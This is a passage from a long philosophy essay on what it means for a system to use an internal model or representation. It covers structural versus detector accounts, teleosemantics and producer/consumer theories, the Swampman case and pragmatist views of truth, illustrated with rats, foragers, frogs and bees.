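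Suppose a rat runs a maze in the dark from memory. The maze has ten junctions, each with one branch that leads toward the food and one dead end that delays the rat by 10 seconds. A rat with a perfect map reaches the food in 60 seconds. We can switch left and right at chosen junctions, either in the rat's map or in the maze.

| Rat's map | Maze | Junctions where they differ | Time to food |
|---|---|---|---|
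| Original | Original | 0 | 60 seconds |
| Switched at junctions 1 to 3 | Original | 3 | 90 seconds |
| Switched at junctions 1 to 3 | Switched at junctions 1 to 3 | 0 | 60 seconds |
| Switched at junctions 1 to 3 | Switched at junctions 4 to 6 | 6 | 120 seconds |

With the same altered map, the rat takes 60, 90 or 120 seconds, so we can't predict its time from the map alone. The number of mismatches predicts the time in every row. The burnt map would fail this test, because redrawing its paths or moving the footbridge wouldn't change the heat.

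Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a similar experiment on place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing matches the layout of the maze. If the rat exploits this match, distorting the pattern should make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion. How far anyone can do this in a living brain depends on experimental methods.

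A closer match between a model and what it represents helps only up to a point. A map that showed every stone would take too long to read, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore claim only that, within some range, success increases as the match gets closer.

In papers from 2015 and 2016, Gładziejewski gave a longer list of conditions, which Facchin summarises. The structure must correspond to its target, and the system must use this correspondence to guide its actions. The structure must be detachable, meaning that it can be used without causal contact with the target. The system must also be able to detect the structure's errors. Paper maps meet all four conditions. For example, we can plan a walk through a city before going there, and if we keep getting lost, we can conclude that the map is wrong.

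The car with the groove meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because if the groove had a bend in the wrong place, the car would hit a wall and keep pushing. Facchin notes that some philosophers think the fourth condition is dispensable, which seems right for a definition of use. The hiker was using the misprinted map before the deep water hinted at a mistake, and would have been using it even if they couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Detecting errors helps an agent keep a good model, but it isn't necessary for using one.

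Detachability distinguishes guidance by a stored model from guidance by the surroundings. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe two people crossing a city. One knows the route by habit and turns left at the church because the church is there. The other follows satellite navigation, so the turns depend partly on what the device has stored. A detector works like the habit, since the surroundings trigger each response. A map can also guide an agent that is nowhere near the place. For example, a rat's place cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes while the rat is planning or asleep.

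Real systems probably combine internal simulation with sensory input. An agent that ran entirely on an internal simulation would drift further from the truth over time. In predictive processing theories, an internal model predicts what the senses will register, and differences between the prediction and the actual signal correct the model.

### Do detectors pass the same tests?

Thermostats pose a problem for this account. Many contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The strip's shapes correspond to temperatures in an orderly way, since the shape for 33 degrees is more like the one for 34 than the one for 17. The thermostat seems to rely on this structural correspondence. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the order is incidental. If we scrambled the shapes so that the one for 33 was more like the one for 17, the thermostat would still work as long as each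 shape put the furnace in the right state, but scrambling the places on a map would make it useless.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, argue that detectors and maps differ only in degree. They point out that the test of success also applies to the frog. If we made its detector cell fire at random, the frog would still flick its tongue, but it would catch fewer flies. Its success depends on how well the cell's firing matches the presence of flies, just as the rat's success depends on how well its map matches the maze.

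Nirshberg and Shapiro also describe a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for each whole gram of weight and does not respond to smaller differences. Its lengths still correspond structurally to weights, if coarsely. The next spring stretches once for every two grams, and so on, up to a spring that stretches only once, at 100 kilograms, and is therefore just a switch that detects heavy objects. Since the correspondence does not disappear at any point in the series, they conclude that a detector is a structural representation with very little structure.

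A difference in degree can still be very large. There are two ways to pair the two lengths of the last spring with "light" and "heavy", and one of them preserves the order. With ten lengths and ten ranges of weight, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and only one preserves the order. A process that relies on the second match therefore relies on a much more specific fact about the spring.

On the scrambled thermostat, Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that we can't tell by looking whether a correspondence is there. They imagine 16 brain cells in a four-by-four sheet, with the middle four switched on, forming a picture of a square. We could rearrange the cells in a row, or scatter them, without changing how later processes treat them. Those processes would still treat one cell as being to the left of another, so the cells would still represent a square.

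The relations that matter are indeed the ones the reading process responds to, whatever the cells look like to us. But the scrambled thermostat has a separate response for each shape, so no process in it responds to relations among the shapes. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept this reasoning for vervet monkeys. If the pitch of the monkeys' alarm calls happened to match how high up each predator usually is, the set of calls still wouldn't represent those heights, because the monkeys respond to each call separately.

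Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that structure can't determine what a representation is about. A rough map of Madison might fit Waterbury equally well, and the bend of a metal strip may match pressure as well as temperature. The strip represents temperature because of the way a thermostat uses it. In a washing machine, the same strip wouldn't control the temperature of any room. They conclude that structural theories have no advantage over detector-based theories, because both need an account of use.

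Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four conditions. The argument for the first two relies on timing. When the temperature rises from warm to hot, a thermostat's strip has to take its "warm" shape and then its "hot" shape. If the shapes came in a different order from the temperatures, the thermostat would malfunction. So every working detector matches its target over time, and its success depends on that match.

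Facchin's examples for the other two conditions are robots. One had to follow a moving target. When the target was out of sight, a touch sensor that fed its noisy output back into itself made the robot spin to look for it. Another robot had units that registered the mismatch between expected and actual input, and it learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. According to Facchin, the second robot contained only detectors and still met all four conditions.

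A thermostat's states match the temperature over time, but the thermostat doesn't use that match. It never compares its present state with an earlier one, and the match follows from its being right at each moment. A hiker whose map gives two coordinates for each of 20 places can use those 40 numbers to work out all 190 distances between the places, including ones she has never visited. A set of detectors would need a separate response for each distance. Facchin thinks that excluding matches over time would be arbitrary and would wrongly exclude many neural networks. We can include these matches and ask whether any process uses relations among the states to get answers that the system hasn't stored one by one.

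Facchin describes a smoke alarm in a building where fires leave heavy toxic fumes near the floor, which the detector can't sense because it is on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the detector senses a fire and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards as the charge drains. Longer fires leave both more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes without any contact with them. The engineer also adds a timer and a heat sensor, which silence the alarm if there was no real fire. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, but Facchin thinks it obviously works as a battery.

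The capacitor could be both a battery and a very simple model, with one quantity and one use for it. If the fumes take 30 minutes to clear and the charge lasts 20, the alarm stops ten minutes too early. If the charge lasts 40, the alarm rings for ten minutes in clean air. Changing the ventilation could fix either mistake by changing how long the fumes take to clear. We need the match between the two durations to explain why the alarm stops at the right time, just as we need the shape of the course to explain why the car gets through.

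Facchin also denies that something is a representation just because success depends on its accuracy. A gun fires more at random the less reliably its firing pin follows the trigger, so the gun's success depends on the pin's accuracy. Some optimistic beliefs also seem to help people because they are false. The firing pin is a good example of an exploited correspondence that isn't a model. The optimistic beliefs are a weaker objection. A hiker might set out more cheerfully with a map that shows every hill as slightly lower than it is, but the error helps only if the map is right about where the hills are.

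In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert (2018) discusses the charge that detectors don't contribute to behaviour as representations. Facchin reports that Rupert answers that detectors count as representations when they belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour by distinctively cognitive processing, which guns lack. Facchin objects that the meaning of "distinctively cognitive" is unclear. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists attribute natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would explain why nobody worries about whether firing pins represent anything, but it makes the difference between detectors and firing pins depend partly on how we view the whole system.

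*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* takes an approach closer to the rat's maze. Even if a sensory state's function is to link one input to one output, we can change the information it carries without changing its causal role. If the animal then does worse, it was relying on that information. This is a good test of whether an animal uses information, but it doesn't distinguish a detector from a model. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) doubts that any version of structural representation can distinguish the two without becoming trivial.

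### Information that nobody can read

These disputes are partly about which notion of representation a researcher needs. Baker and colleagues sort the existing notions into three levels, according to whether a state must be informative, potentially useful or actually used to count as a representation. The first level is so broad that a person's heart rate counts as a representation of how excited they are. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because different projects need different notions.

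Machine-learning researchers often work at the first level. They call the activity in any hidden layer of a network a representation of the input, and then ask how good it is. Someone who adapts a trained network to a new task needs the right information to be accessible, whether or not the original network used it. Neuroscientists may show only that some neurons respond to a stimulus, although people often take the word "representation" to imply that other brain areas use the information. Philosophers are more likely to require a causal role in behaviour, and some also require a history of selection.

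Cao's *What are representations for?* (2022) draws a similar contrast. By "representation", neuroscientists often mean a pattern of activity that varies with something of interest, while philosophers and psychologists often mean a state that carries information for a user. But the disciplines may differ less than this suggests. Favela and Machery found little variation between disciplines in how researchers apply the term. They also found that researchers were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and preferred to describe the brain's responses in causal terms.

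The second level includes format because information can be present but inaccessible. Baker and colleagues compare the signals leaving the retina to an encrypted file, which we might say represents its contents only for those who can decrypt it. Suppose a hiker has an encrypted map of a moor but not the 128-bit key. Almost certainly, only one key would turn the file into a sensible map, so in principle the file determines where the footbridge is. But finding the key by trial and error could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so in practice the hiker can't use the file to find the bridge.

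Encryption can also remove the information from the file altogether. If the key is random, as long as the map, and never reused, the file contains information about the moor only when combined with the key.

The forager can have a similar problem with just two bits. Suppose it stores the colour bit (1 for red) and the odd-rule bit (1 for red-edible and green-toxic), which together are worth 0.5 per fruit. To get this value, it has to compare the two bits and eat when they are equal.

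Now suppose that the part of the forager that controls eating is a linear reader. It can only multiply each bit by a fixed weight, add the results, and eat if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights gets all four kinds of fruit right. The reader can get at most three right, for example by eating only when both bits are 1, which earns 0.25. If the forager stored just the edibility bit, which is half as much information, the same reader would earn twice as much, 0.5.

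Neuroscientists often use linear readers to test whether information in one brain area is usable by the next. Baker and colleagues warn that this standard may be too strict, because single neurons can do more than add up their inputs, and also too lenient, because each neuron usually receives input from only a small share of the others. Information also has to reach its reader in time, so even a perfectly formatted signal is no use to a brain area that has no connection to its source.

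A system may ignore information that it could easily read, so a usable format doesn't establish use. We can also know that an animal uses a state without knowing the state's format. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving spots and guides the capture of prey, but they still debate the format and content of its representations.

### A definition, and some foragers to test it

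We can combine these ideas into a definition. A process uses a stored structure as a model of some part of the world if it meets three conditions:

1. The process responds differently to different states of the structure.
2. How well it does at its task depends on the match between the structure and that part of the world. Spoiling the match makes the results worse, and a compensating change in the world restores them.
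3. It relies on relations among the structure's parts or states to get answers that the system hasn't stored one by one.

The first two conditions are enough for using information, and the third makes that information a model. Format needs no separate condition, because a process that can't read the structure will fail the second condition.

The third condition comes in degrees, as Nirshberg and Shapiro would expect. A firing pin with two positions doesn't meet it at all. An ordinary thermostat meets it slightly, because one contact point deals with every temperature beyond the threshold. Facchin's capacitor also meets it slightly, because a larger charge lasts longer. A hiker's map meets it much more fully.

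A structure that meets the third condition well can usually serve more than one action. The same map can help someone find the bridge or avoid it. Cao quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who describes internal states that track the world without having the function of controlling particular behaviours. Ward (2026) applies a version of this idea to directive states, which specify what a system should do, and counts them as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours.

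We can test the first two conditions on the forager that stores one bit about whether a fruit is edible. The table below uses the same payoffs as before. The sorting process puts fruits marked "edible" in the red basket and the rest in the green one.

| What reads the edibility bit | Does flipping the bit change behaviour? | Average payoff if the bit is always right | If it is right 75% of the time | If it is right 50% of the time |
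|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eating process | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nothing (the forager eats whatever lies nearest) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The sorting process | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The eating process, with crossed wires | Yes | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

If nothing reads the bit, the forager fails the first condition, however accurate the bit is. If only the sorting process reads it, the bit does affect behaviour, because flipping it sends the fruit to the other basket. But half of the fruits end up in the wrong basket whether or not the bit is accurate. Like the heat from the burnt map, this effect on sorting doesn't depend on whether the bit correctly records edibility.

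Whether the sorting process uses the bit depends on the fruit as well as the wiring. In a forest where 90% of edible fruits and only 10% of toxic ones were red, the same process would put 90% of fruits in the right basket and earn 0.8. It would then be using the bit, but as a clue to colour.

The eating process doesn't use a model even when it reads the bit correctly, because there are only two states and each has its own response. Unlike the forager with the table, the forager that stores 0.8 for the path to the northern clearing meets the third condition, because it works out its choices by a method that relies on 0.8 being more than 0.7 and less than 0.9.

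The forager with crossed wires is harder to classify. Its payoff depends on the match, but it does worse the more accurate the bit is. We could say that the bit means "edible" and the eating process misuses it, or that the eating process correctly reads the bit as "toxic" and whatever sets the bit is at fault. Both descriptions fit every row of the table and every experiment we could do on the match. To choose between them, we need some way to determine what the bit is for, such as looking at the history that put it there.

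## Can selection history say what a model is for?

Suppose the ancestors of the forager with crossed wires had detectors that set the bit to 1 for edible fruits, and eating processes that ate the fruits marked 1. They ate well and left many offspring, until a mutation reversed the eating process. Given this history, a 1 still stands for "edible" and the eating process is faulty. But the ancestors might instead have marked toxic fruits with a 1 and eaten those marked 0, until a mutation reversed the detector. In that case, a 1 stands for "toxic" and the detector is faulty. The forager could be physically identical in both cases.

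Teleosemantics uses selected functions to settle what a representation is about. A trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection, learning or a similar process favoured it. Pumping blood is the function of hearts because it helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart that can't pump still has this function, so it is malfunctioning. A trait can even fail to perform its function most of the time. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

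Traits can also lose functions. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but flight is no longer a function of penguins' flippers. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) explains that some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for.

### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan and Papineau, who developed teleosemantics in the 1980s, place a representation between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which acts on it. In Papineau's account, the consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E. The content of R is the consumer's success condition C, which is the condition that ensures that B achieves E, and R is true if C holds.

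The vervet monkeys' alarm call for eagles is an example. R is the call, and the consumers are the monkeys that hear it. They respond by looking up (B), which helps them survive (E) if an eagle is overhead and otherwise wastes effort. C is therefore the presence of an eagle, and the call means "eagle". Even if clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls, they wouldn't be part of the content, because the content depends on when looking up helps the monkeys survive. The same reasoning applies inside one monkey, with its visual system as the producer and the system that controls its movements as the consumer.

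The selection-history account also applies to the deer whose sensitive alarm was false ten times out of eleven. The deer benefited only from the 99 alarms that a predator set off, so the alarm means "predator". A deer that runs from the wind is therefore mistaken, even though its alarm is well worth having.

Papineau thinks that this account avoids a regress. If a sentence has its meaning because people interpret it, and interpreting it takes a further thought, we have to explain what gives that thought its meaning. On this account, a monkey interprets the eagle call just by acting in a way that is appropriate when an eagle is near. The account does need a working producer and consumer to start with. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what determines content within such a system, but not how such a system first arises.

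Burge objects that accuracy and biological success are different standards, and his objection applies directly to this account. Papineau replies with the example of a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst has served its purpose, but its belief hasn't performed its function of guiding the monkey to water in the stream.

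A harder case is a belief that helps people because it is false. Suppose most people overestimate their social status, and this makes them more enterprising. Papineau suggests that the belief then has two functions, boosting enterprise and guiding people towards what they want, and that only the guiding function determines content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs an accurate belief about their status to guide them. This is plausible, but if selection favoured both effects, something other than selection must determine which one fixes the content.

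### Messages that nobody has sent before

If a signal got its content only from what earlier copies of it achieved, a new signal would have no content. Honeybees often send new signals. A bee that has found nectar dances for the others, and the direction and duration of its waggling indicate where the nectar is. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of a two-second vertical waggle that stands for nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

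Suppose each second of waggling stands for 200 metres, and a bee waggles for 3.7 seconds at 52 degrees to the right of vertical. The bees that watch it fly 740 metres, 52 degrees to the right of the sun (B). They do this to collect nectar (E), and will succeed if there is nectar at that spot (C). The dance means that there is nectar at that spot, even if no bee has ever performed that exact dance before.

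Selection favoured the bees' whole system of dancing and following, in which any change in the dance corresponds to a change in the location of the nectar. According to Millikan, a new dance gets a derived function from this system. She compares the dance to the colour of a chameleon on a branch of an unusual brown. Perhaps no chameleon has ever turned that shade before, but the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches the animal's colour to whatever is behind it.

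Past dances alone can't establish the rule for converting a dance's duration into distance. They fit a rule of 200 metres per second, but they also fit one that differs only in that 3.7 seconds stands for 50 metres. We can dismiss the odd rule because bees do the conversion in the same way for every dance. A derived function therefore depends on how the bees work as well as on what helped their ancestors.

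Shea explains that, for Millikan, a dance's content has to explain why the response to that particular dance succeeds. Every successful dance helps the hive survive, but that doesn't explain why these bees should fly 740 metres and not 400, so the dance doesn't mean "something here will help the hive survive". Gravity isn't part of the content either, since it is the same for every dance.

Papineau extends derived functions to human thought. Perhaps nobody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, but the thought gets its content from a system that combines simpler concepts.

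### Fly, food or speck?

A frog flicks its tongue at anything nearby that is small, dark and moving, which is often a fly but may be a speck of dirt. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine what the frog's visual state represents. If the flies in a pond were exactly the small, dark, moving things there, then detecting flies would have helped frogs just as much as detecting small, dark, moving things.

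The problem remains if some of the specks are dirt. By responding to specks, the state led ancestral frogs to catch flies, and the food let them leave more offspring. Selection favoured the state for all of these effects. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose among them.

| Philosopher | What the frog's state means | Reason | Is a frog that snaps at dirt mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Snapping helped ancestral frogs when it got them food | Yes |
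| Papineau | Flying insect | Catching insects is the prey-catching system's own job | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | The visual system can respond only to these features | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | All of these properties helped cause the selection | Yes |
| Martínez | Fly | Being a fly explains why these properties occur together | Yes |

Millikan's answer seems to make the state's meaning too specific. Neither an infected fly nor a healthy fly with a crow beside it would have helped a frog, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no signals that carry such detailed information. But suppose that 80 of every 100 specks are flies, and 72 of those flies are healthy. When there is a speck, there is then a 72% chance that healthy food is in front of the frog, so the speck carries some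 information about health, if only because most flies are healthy.

Papineau asks which job belongs to the prey-catching system alone. If the frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, some other part of the frog has failed. So the content concerns catching insects, not digesting them or having offspring. A desire for food could determine the content instead, but frogs seem to have no central system in which beliefs serve desires. One channel of visual information guides prey-catching, and others help frogs get around obstacles or escape looming threats.

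The philosopher Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the representation. In her view, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. It has never been sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. The state it produces also responds to patterns of light, but doesn't represent them, because responding to the light was only a means of responding to the small, dark, moving things. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt makes no mistake. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when some frogs with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

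Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy animal misrepresent something. Papineau is consistent in excusing the prey-catching system when the stomach fails but not when the speck is dirt. When the stomach fails, another part of the frog has failed at its own job, but no other part has the job of making sure that the specks are flies.

The choice between producer and consumer is starker in a story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski about an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives the kimu a state that responds to red things and makes the kimu approach them. They climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, which takes them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spread only for this reason, so consumer-based theories imply that the state means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski thinks it obviously means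 "red", because a kimu would run straight into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

Papineau answers that "no snorf here" is a natural reading if the state only ever triggers this one response. If the state also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, redness might well be the condition for success at all these tasks. A wider range of goals would then change what the state represents, just as it changed which perceptions evolved in Berke and colleagues' simulations.

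Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses a real example, a set of dragonfly neurons that stay silent unless a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. When they fire, the dragonfly darts off on a course that leads to its prey about 95% of the time. Artiga thinks a consumer-based theory can rule out the claim that these neurons represent light on the retina, because the dragonfly needs to catch an insect, not light. But the insect's small size, its nutritional value and the fact that it is a mosquito all help to explain why catching it was useful, and the theory doesn't tell us which of these the neurons represent. Other philosophers, including Dennett, don't mind if such simple states have no single precise content.

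Comparing two ponds shows what depends on the choice. Suppose 100 specks pass a frog each day in each pond. In the first pond they are all flies, and in the second 50 are flies and 50 are drifting seeds. The frog's state matches the presence of specks perfectly in both ponds, but if it catches everything it snaps at, it eats 100 flies in the first and 50 in the second. We need to know how well its state matches the presence of food to explain how well it eats, and we need the features that Neander lists to explain how its eyes pick out targets. Selection involved both the food and these features, so the history of selection doesn't force us to choose between them.

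### Functions that come from learning

In Fred Dretske's information-based version of teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Dretske tested this idea on the example of ocean-floor bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria downwards, away from oxygen, which harms them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do.

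In 1986 Dretske proposed that only learning could settle such cases. If an animal can always learn new signs of food, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of the food. He later argued that a state gets the kind of content that can explain behaviour from learning. Suppose a rat presses a lever when it hears a tone, and gets food. The reward strengthens the link between hearing the tone and pressing the lever, so the rat's internal state comes to control its movements because the state indicates the tone. But some perception is innate, and it seems to guide behaviour too.

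Shea agrees that learning matters, but finds Millikan's treatment of it too limited. Babies seem to have a mechanism that evolved to keep track of familiar people by their faces. When a baby learns to recognise its father, the new representation can get the derived function of tracking him. But someone might learn the song of a loon, a water bird, through a general ability to find patterns in sounds. The new state might have the function of tracking loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound, and the evolved function of finding patterns is too general to determine which.

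Shea also doubts that we can usually find consumers in the brain. Brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and behaviour often depends on many representations at once, so there may be no separate part that takes in these representations and produces the behaviour.

Shea's alternative begins with what a whole system achieves. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and some process has stabilised it. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Shea also allows functions that come from a designer.

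Internal states get their content from relations that help the system perform its task function. These may be correlations, as between a neuron's firing and a sound, or structural correspondences, as between a map and a maze. When our rat has learned to reach food in a dark maze, the reward has stabilised that outcome. If the rat can reach the food from several starting points, the outcome is also robust. The match between its map and the maze helps explain how the rat reaches the food, so the map represents the maze's layout, even though no earlier rat has been in that maze.

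Some critics think Shea's requirements are too weak, because they let in systems that don't represent anything. His account may also assign contents that are too specific, as Millikan's does. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) considers Shea's account useful because it loosens the tie to evolution. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly argues that training a language model is a selection process, and that a configuration of the network's weights has the function of reducing errors during training. That may be enough to give the weights a function. But if the training rewards only the correct prediction of text, it favours anything that improves predictions, so we would still need to find out whether a particular state helps by tracking the world or by tracking patterns in the words.

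### Information that nobody has used yet

In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it can't yet exploit. They think cognitive science needs to allow for this, and that no version of teleosemantics can, because teleosemantics ties content to functions. They suspect philosophers have overlooked the problem partly by confusing representing something with indicating it.

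Suppose a hiker can follow the paths on her map but can't read its contour lines. When she learns to read them, she seems to discover something the map showed all along. Teleosemantics can explain this, because a cartographer drew the lines for people who can read them. Nobody designed the map in a rat's brain, so it is a better test of the theory.

Suppose a rat's map stores the positions of 20 places, one of which has food, and the rat has only ever used the map to judge its distance from the food. That use involves 19 distances, but the same positions also determine the 171 distances between the other places. If the rat has a process that can work out the distance between any two positions, those 171 distances can have content through derived functions, just as a bee dance can when no bee has performed it before.

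But perhaps the rat's process works only for distances to the food. Teleosemantics then implies that the map doesn't represent the other 171 distances. Its defenders can still say that the map contains information about them, which would explain why the rat learns shortcuts quickly once it develops a new way of reading the map. They also have a reason not to count all such information as content. Shea notes that a theory of representation based on correspondence alone is implausibly liberal, and we saw that even a rock's states can correspond to fruit.

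The two sides disagree most clearly about errors. Suppose the rat's map puts two places at the right distance from the food but much too far from each other. If unexploited content is real, the map is already wrong about the distance between them, whereas a teleosemanticist would say there is no error until some process has the function of using that distance.

Teleosemantics therefore has trouble explaining first uses. When the rat first reads its map in the new way and takes a shortcut, it is already using the map as a model by the definition given earlier. But if no selection or learning has yet favoured the new process, and the process has no derived function either, teleosemantics can't explain the shortcut by saying that the map represented the distance correctly. After a few rewards, teleosemantics can give that explanation, even though the map and the process that reads it may not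 have changed.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and molecules there happen to form an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and goes home, and nobody notices a difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped Swampman's brain, and he is using it for the first time. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that none of his states has content, so he doesn't believe that he is going home.

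Many supporters of teleosemantics, once including Papineau, have accepted this conclusion. They argue that a good theory can overrule intuition, as biology did when it stopped counting whales as fish. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau says a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him reconsider by asking whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. If they have no representations, they can't make plans or pursue projects, and many people think it is acceptable to kill cows because cows can't do these things. Papineau agreed that killing a Swampman for meat would clearly be wrong.

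Papineau's new reply compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water doesn't refute that discovery. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about the actual world, in which the states that play the role of beliefs all have a history of selection. An imaginary Swampman can have beliefs without making this claim false.

Papineau accepts that a real Swampman would refute the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think there are already real cases close enough to be a problem for it. Others argue that if a Swampman could have beliefs, then beliefs can't simply be states with a certain history. Millikan and Neander reply that a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, just as water without H₂O is.

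The comparison with water also has a weakness. The structure of H₂O explains how water behaves now, whereas Papineau concedes that a history of selection isn't a present cause of behaviour. He still thinks the history is worth knowing. If someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, knowing that it was designed as a bicycle helps us understand its quirks. This is a good reason to study the history of a brain state, but not to think that the state's content consists in that history.

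Abram Demski holds that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he presents the problem as a choice between two senses of "optimised". A thing is "historically optimized" if some process, such as evolution or learning, made it fit a purpose. It is "structurally optimized" if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves a purpose, however it came about. Swampman's first thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

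Both options have a drawback. If meaning requires a history, Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, but if structure is enough, the atoms in a cloud of gas mean something when they happen to spell out "1+1=2" for an instant. Demski thinks we can choose either, and adds that the drawback of the historical option may be smaller than it seems. As Swampman looked around, his brain would start to correct his thoughts, which would give them a history, while the gas would simply scatter. Shea's account also lets functions arise within a single lifetime, through learning or survival. But neither proposal covers Swampman's first step, because he hasn't yet had time to build up any history.

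In a comment on Demski's essay, James Diacoumis suggests a way to distinguish Swampman from the gas without any history. Swampman's brain has parts that produce representations and parts that consume them, and the gas has neither. This fits our definition of use, by which Swampman uses the map in his head from his first step home. Diacoumis admits that without a history, several consumers might each explain what a state is for.

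Some philosophers try to explain functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's heart and brain have functions as soon as they exist.

This doesn't help with crossed wires. Suppose lightning makes a copy of the forager that eats only toxic fruits. Changing the copy's detector to mark edible fruits with a 0 would save it, but so would changing its eating process to eat the fruits marked 1, so we can't tell from its structure which part is broken. We could settle this for the original forager by looking at its ancestry, but the copy has no ancestors.

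## Can usefulness be defined without circularity?

When we called the forager's lightning copy broken because it eats toxic fruit, we assumed that its goal is to eat well. Any definition of usefulness needs a goal or standard of this kind. The definition becomes circular if we say that the goal is whatever the forager wants, that what it wants depends on what its internal states are about, and that what they are about depends on when it is useful to act on them.

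Definitions can refer to each other without harm. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each relate x to y, and together they fix x at 6 and y at 4. The equations y = 2x and x = y/2 also relate x to y, but every value of x satisfies them. A circle of definitions is vicious if, like the second pair, it leaves open what it was meant to settle. An explanation can also be circular, if it includes the fact it is meant to explain.

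### Truth as what pays

The American philosopher William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that truths have only one thing in common, that they "pay". In the sequel, *The Meaning of Truth*, he accepted that a true idea is one that agrees with reality. He wanted to know what this agreement amounts to when an idea doesn't copy its object, so he asked what difference the idea's truth would make to someone's life. Rasmussen (2024), in *Russell, James, and Rorty*, sums up James's position as "a belief is bound to be true if it is useful".

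Bertrand Russell, who criticised pragmatism in two of his *Philosophical Essays* (1910), thought that defining truth as usefulness led to a regress. Suppose a hiker believes that the footbridge is upstream. If "true" means "useful to believe", then to find out whether her belief is true, she has to find out whether it is useful. That means finding out whether it is true that the belief is useful, and so whether it is useful to believe that it is useful, and so on without end. Russell also pointed out that usefulness could be a reliable sign of truth without being what truth is. If a library's catalogue is perfect, a book is in the library exactly when the catalogue lists it, but "the book is in the library" doesn't mean "the catalogue lists the book".

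James replied to such criticism that good consequences explain why people form and keep beliefs, and that he had not offered them as a premise for inferring that a belief is true. Kaag, in *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, also thinks that Russell attacked a caricature of James, who saw inquiry as a continual negotiation with a world that resists us.

James's reply stops the regress, since a belief can be useful whether or not anyone has checked. But the hiker's belief in an upstream bridge is then useful only if it gets her across the river. Whether it does is a fact about her, the river and the bridge, and that fact isn't made true by being useful to believe. So the circularity is a problem only for someone who wants to define all truth as usefulness, which we don't need to do to define usefulness. The forager's edibility bit is worth 0.5 per fruit because of how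 many fruits are edible and what happens when the forager eats them, and neither depends on what anyone finds useful to believe.

### Beliefs defined by desires, and desires by beliefs

In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using usefulness to define what a belief is about. A chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous, so on this proposal the chicken believes that they are poisonous. The philosopher Jamie Whyte later developed this idea into a theory called success semantics. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out two of its principles:

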